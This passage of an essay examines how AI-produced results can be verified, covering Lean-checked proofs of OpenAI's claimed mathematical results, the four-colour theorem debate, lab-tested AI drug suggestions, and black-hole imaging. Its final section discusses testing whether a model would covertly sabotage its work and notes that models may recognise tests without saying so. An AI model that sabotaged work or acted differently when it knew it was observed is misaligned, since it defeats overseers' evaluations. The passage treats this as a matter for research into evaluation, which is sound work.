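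A track record also requires someone to find out which answers were right. Nobody yet knows the answer to an unsolved mathematical problem, and success on solved problems may not carry over to harder ones. In February 2026, AI systems attempted ten research-level problems in a challenge called First Proof. Scientific American reported that experts almost immediately questioned several solutions that had at first looked credible. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) concedes that solutions to such problems are hard to verify without expert review.

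### Proofs that a small program can check

Mathematics has another way to check an answer that nobody knew beforehand. In a proof assistant such as Lean, the author writes the theorem and its proof in a formal language. A small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the axioms or earlier steps by one of a fixed list of rules. If the proof contains "$x$ is even" and "if $x$ is even, then $x^2$ is even", the kernel accepts "$x^2$ is even" as the next step. It would reject that step if the second line were about $y$ instead.

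It makes no difference whether a professor, a student or a language model wrote the proof, or how they found it. Someone who accepts the result has to trust the kernel, which is short enough for experts to inspect, and the computer that runs it. They also have to know that the formal theorem means what they think it means.

A reader who doesn't know Lean's definitions can easily misread what a proof establishes. In Lean, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 equals 0. The kernel will therefore accept as valid a proof that $n - (n+1) = 0$ for every natural number $n$, although in ordinary arithmetic the answer is −1. A Lean file can also contain the word "sorry", which marks a step that the author has left unproved. When OpenAI announced solutions to ten old problems in August 2026, Quartz (2026) reported that their Lean proofs contained no such gaps.

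On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced that a model had proved part of the Yang–Mills problem, one of seven problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. This part asks whether the theory behind much of particle physics has a sound mathematical basis. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that five physicists recruited by OpenAI said two weeks later that they were satisfied. They had checked that the formal theorem matched the problem and relied on Lean, a proof-checking program, to check the steps. The formal proof has about a million lines. The physicists said "we do not claim to fully understand" the 1,147-page version in ordinary mathematical prose, which OpenAI had not released.

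Lean does not check the prose version of a proof. In September, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented a written proof and a Lean proof that the equations for fluid motion can break down in finite time. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026), by a team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge, shows that the two proofs handle a term involving pressure differently. The written proof takes out the fourth power of a function, while the Lean proof takes out the second power and does not rely on an earlier result that the written proof cites. Hansen thinks the Lean proof does solve the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. Even so, a mathematician who wants to reuse a step from the paper can't assume that Lean has checked it.

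### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. The model had attempted about 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. In late November, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported that about 42% of the main results had a Lean proof. OpenAI called the manuscripts raw research data and warned that results without a Lean proof might contain errors.

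OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts the day after releasing them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others depended on. OpenAI also revised 14 more. It says an internal audit found the problems, according to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, whereas Infobae credits outside experts with finding the error. Lean would have rejected the faulty argument if someone had tried to formalise it as written.

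Three withdrawals out of 722 would be an error rate of 0.4% only if someone had checked all the others, and few people have had time to do that. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in number theory, his own field. Only seven seemed relevant to him and only one had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but thinks that some of the proofs without Lean verification contain errors, possibly serious ones. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI junk. Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile found that the papers he had looked at cited other researchers better.

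These are mostly first impressions, not full reviews. The independent panel of mathematicians that OpenAI consulted about the release had not endorsed the findings either, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. Outsiders can rerun the check on results with a Lean proof, but an expert in the field still has to read each formal theorem and its definitions. For the other results, an expert must read the whole argument. Alex Townsend of Cornell University thinks OpenAI should have announced the verified manuscripts first.

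Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the problems that the model failed to solve, which would help people estimate its track record. To do that, they would need to know how often it presented a wrong proof as correct. A model that solves 10% of problems and offers no proof for the rest deserves more trust than one that solves 10% and claims to have solved them all.

### Proof without understanding

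Mathematicians had a similar debate after 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem. It states that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two neighbouring countries share a colour. Appel and Haken reduced the problem to nearly 2,000 arrangements of countries and had a computer check them. The checking was far too much work for a person to repeat by hand.

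In *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979), the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that accepting this result changed what counts as a proof. Mathematicians had expected to survey a proof, meaning to go through it and see for themselves that it works. Here they relied on a computer run, which Tymoczko compared to an experiment. He imagined a brilliant Martian mathematician, Simon, whose early proofs others could follow. Later, Simon announced results that they could not check, and they accepted these because "Simon says" so. Tymoczko thought an appeal to a computer had the same form, although people have better evidence that computers are reliable.

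When a language model produces a proof that nobody has verified, people can rely only on the model's record, as they do with Simon. A Lean proof removes the need to trust its author, as did Georges Gonthier's 2005 proof of the four-colour theorem, which another proof assistant, Coq, could check in full. Tymoczko's point still applies to the kernel, the small program that checks the proof, and to the hardware, because people trust both partly on the basis that they have worked before. But the kernel has checked a great many proofs, whereas a model's record on easier problems is weaker evidence about its next hard one.

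People can also accept that a theorem is true but complain that they don't understand why. Melissa Lee of Monash University wrote that a colleague could not understand the manuscript on one of his favourite problems, according to Infobae. A *Financial Times* editorial quoted in The Week's *Proof* warns that skipping to an "opaque" solution could deprive people of knowledge they would have gained along the way. That would be a serious loss, since mathematicians often value a proof for methods they can use elsewhere, but it gives no reason to doubt the theorem. Understanding helps justify a conclusion mainly when someone compares the formal theorem with the intended one, because a person who knows the subject is more likely to notice a wrong definition.

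### Testing a model's suggestions in the laboratory

A proof can't settle how the physical world behaves, so people have to find that out by measuring. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result is about equations that describe fluids, and real water doesn't necessarily do everything the equations allow.

*Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (Duede, 2022) uses a distinction from philosophy between the context of discovery, where scientists come up with an idea, and the context of justification, where they support it. If a model contributes only to discovery, its opacity doesn't weaken the evidence that scientists collect afterwards.

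The antibiotic halicin is an example. In *A Deep Learning Approach to Antibiotic Discovery* (2020), Stokes, Yang and colleagues trained a network on 2,335 molecules and whether each one stopped *E. coli* from growing. The network then ranked thousands of molecules from a library of drugs and drug candidates. The researchers tested 99 of the highest-ranked molecules in the laboratory, and 51 stopped the bacteria from growing. Only two of 63 low-ranked molecules did. One of the 51, which they named halicin, also worked against infections in mice.

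The comparison with low-ranked molecules shows that the ranking was informative. But nearly half of the network's top suggestions failed, so a high rank alone was weak evidence that a particular molecule would work. The laboratory test of halicin was much stronger evidence, and would have been even if the researchers had picked the molecule at random. The test did not show that halicin is safe or effective in people.

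Testing a mechanism is harder than testing a prediction. Durán describes how researchers used BenevolentAI, a system that searches biomedical data, to look for existing drugs that might treat COVID-19, and it identified the arthritis drug baricitinib. The system stores information as a graph of links between drugs, proteins and diseases, and this graph suggested two ways the drug might help. Baricitinib could make it harder for the virus to enter cells by acting on the proteins AAK1 and GAK, and it could reduce inflammation by acting on JAK1 and JAK2. The graph is much easier to read than a neural network's activations, but its links are still only hypotheses about what happens in a patient.

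Stebbing, Krishnan and colleagues tested the first route in *Mechanism of baricitinib supports artificial intelligence-predicted testing in COVID-19 patients* (2020). They found that baricitinib binds strongly to AAK1 and GAK and reduced infection in clusters of human liver cells. RECOVERY, a large British trial, then gave the drug to about half of 8,156 hospital patients. Within 28 days, 12% of those assigned the drug had died, compared with 14% of the others.

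The trial justified using baricitinib, but it could not show which mechanism saved lives. The drug might have helped only by reducing inflammation, even though it also blocks infection in liver cells. A trial comparing it with a drug that acts only on JAK1 and JAK2 would help to separate these two effects.

### Cross-checking images of black holes

Astronomers cannot run an experiment on a black hole. The Event Horizon Telescope, which produced the first image of one in 2019, combines measurements from radio dishes around the world, but these measurements leave large gaps. Many different images fit the data, so the imaging software has to fill the gaps with assumptions, such as that brightness changes smoothly. The analysis is also slow (the 2019 image used data from 2017), and machine learning could speed it up.

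Doboszewski and Elder argue that astronomers can trust opaque methods for this, and propose four conditions:

1. The training data cover a wide range of physically reasonable possibilities.
2. The researchers keep track of biases that their choices may introduce.
3. They test the method in a domain that people have already explored by other means.
4. Its results agree with those of independent methods.

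The first two always apply but aren't enough by themselves. The third applies to familiar cases, such as new observations of the same black hole at the same resolution, and the fourth to unfamiliar ones.

Their example of familiar ground is a search for asteroids in old images from the Hubble Space Telescope. Volunteers marked 1,488 asteroid trails, and a network trained on these found 2,487 more candidates, of which experts confirmed 1,701. Doboszewski and Elder conclude that the network's opacity did no harm, because experts could check its output. Those checks mattered, since they left about a third of the candidates unconfirmed. The network saved a great deal of searching, but the experts' judgement justifies the final list.

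An image from a method called PRIMO is harder to evaluate. PRIMO learned from 30,720 simulated snapshots of black holes how coarse and fine features go together. It then used the 2017 data on the black hole in the galaxy M87 to produce an image about twice as sharp as the original, with details finer than the telescopes can resolve. PRIMO doesn't currently use a deep network, but it is still opaque because the simulations are so complex that researchers can't always tell which assumption causes a mismatch with the observations.

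For M87, some simulations match the observations, and PRIMO also recovered accurate images in tests when researchers trained it on patterns of noise instead of simulations. For the black hole at the centre of the Milky Way, no simulation reproduces everything astronomers have measured, so a sharp image from PRIMO could contain details that come from faulty simulations. If a second method trained on the same simulations produced the same details, the agreement would offer little reassurance, because the same fault could have affected both. Doboszewski and Elder therefore ask astronomers to demonstrate that the methods are independent and not just count how many agree.

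### Forecasts and a model's own aims

Long-range forecasts are difficult to justify in any of these ways. Suppose a model predicts that a country's population will halve by 2076. No experiment can test the prediction before then, and a proof could show only that the number follows from certain assumptions. The model may have a good record on one-year forecasts, but those are a different kind of case. The rule of three assumes independent cases, so even 300 fifty-year forecasts would not satisfy it if a single war or pandemic could upset most of them. Other models may agree because they learned from the same publications.

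Reading the model's internals can't show what will happen in 2076 either, but it might show what the forecast is based on. The forecast may depend on an assumption that birth rates will stay constant, or it may repeat an old projection without any new calculation. A demographer could then examine the assumption or look up the projection. People could also check what the forecast implies for the next few years, such as the number of births in 2030, and lose confidence in it early if those numbers turn out wrong.

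Suppose a developer wants to know about a model's aims, such as whether it would sabotage its work if it could do so without being caught. The model's denial is not independent evidence, because it is part of the model's account of itself. The developer could run 300 staged tests and find no sabotage, but the rule of three applies only if the tests are the same kind of case as real use. They may not be, because Anthropic's researchers found signs that a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

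Examining a model's internals could contribute more to finding out what the model aims at than it does to a diagnosis, because the question is about the model itself. A finding about its internal states can therefore bear directly on the answer. The tool that produced the finding still needs validation, and a model may have no single state that corresponds to an aim.

Looking inside the model may be most useful for improving the tests. If researchers could locate the state that encodes "this is a test", they could suppress it and run the 300 tests again. Any sabotage that appeared only then would be visible in the model's behaviour, so the developer would not have to rely on anyone's description of the model's aims. The researchers would first have to check that the intervention had not simply damaged the model, for example by comparing its effects with those of a random change of the same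 size. If no sabotage appeared, the model might be harmless, or it might have recognised the tests through another state that the researchers had missed.
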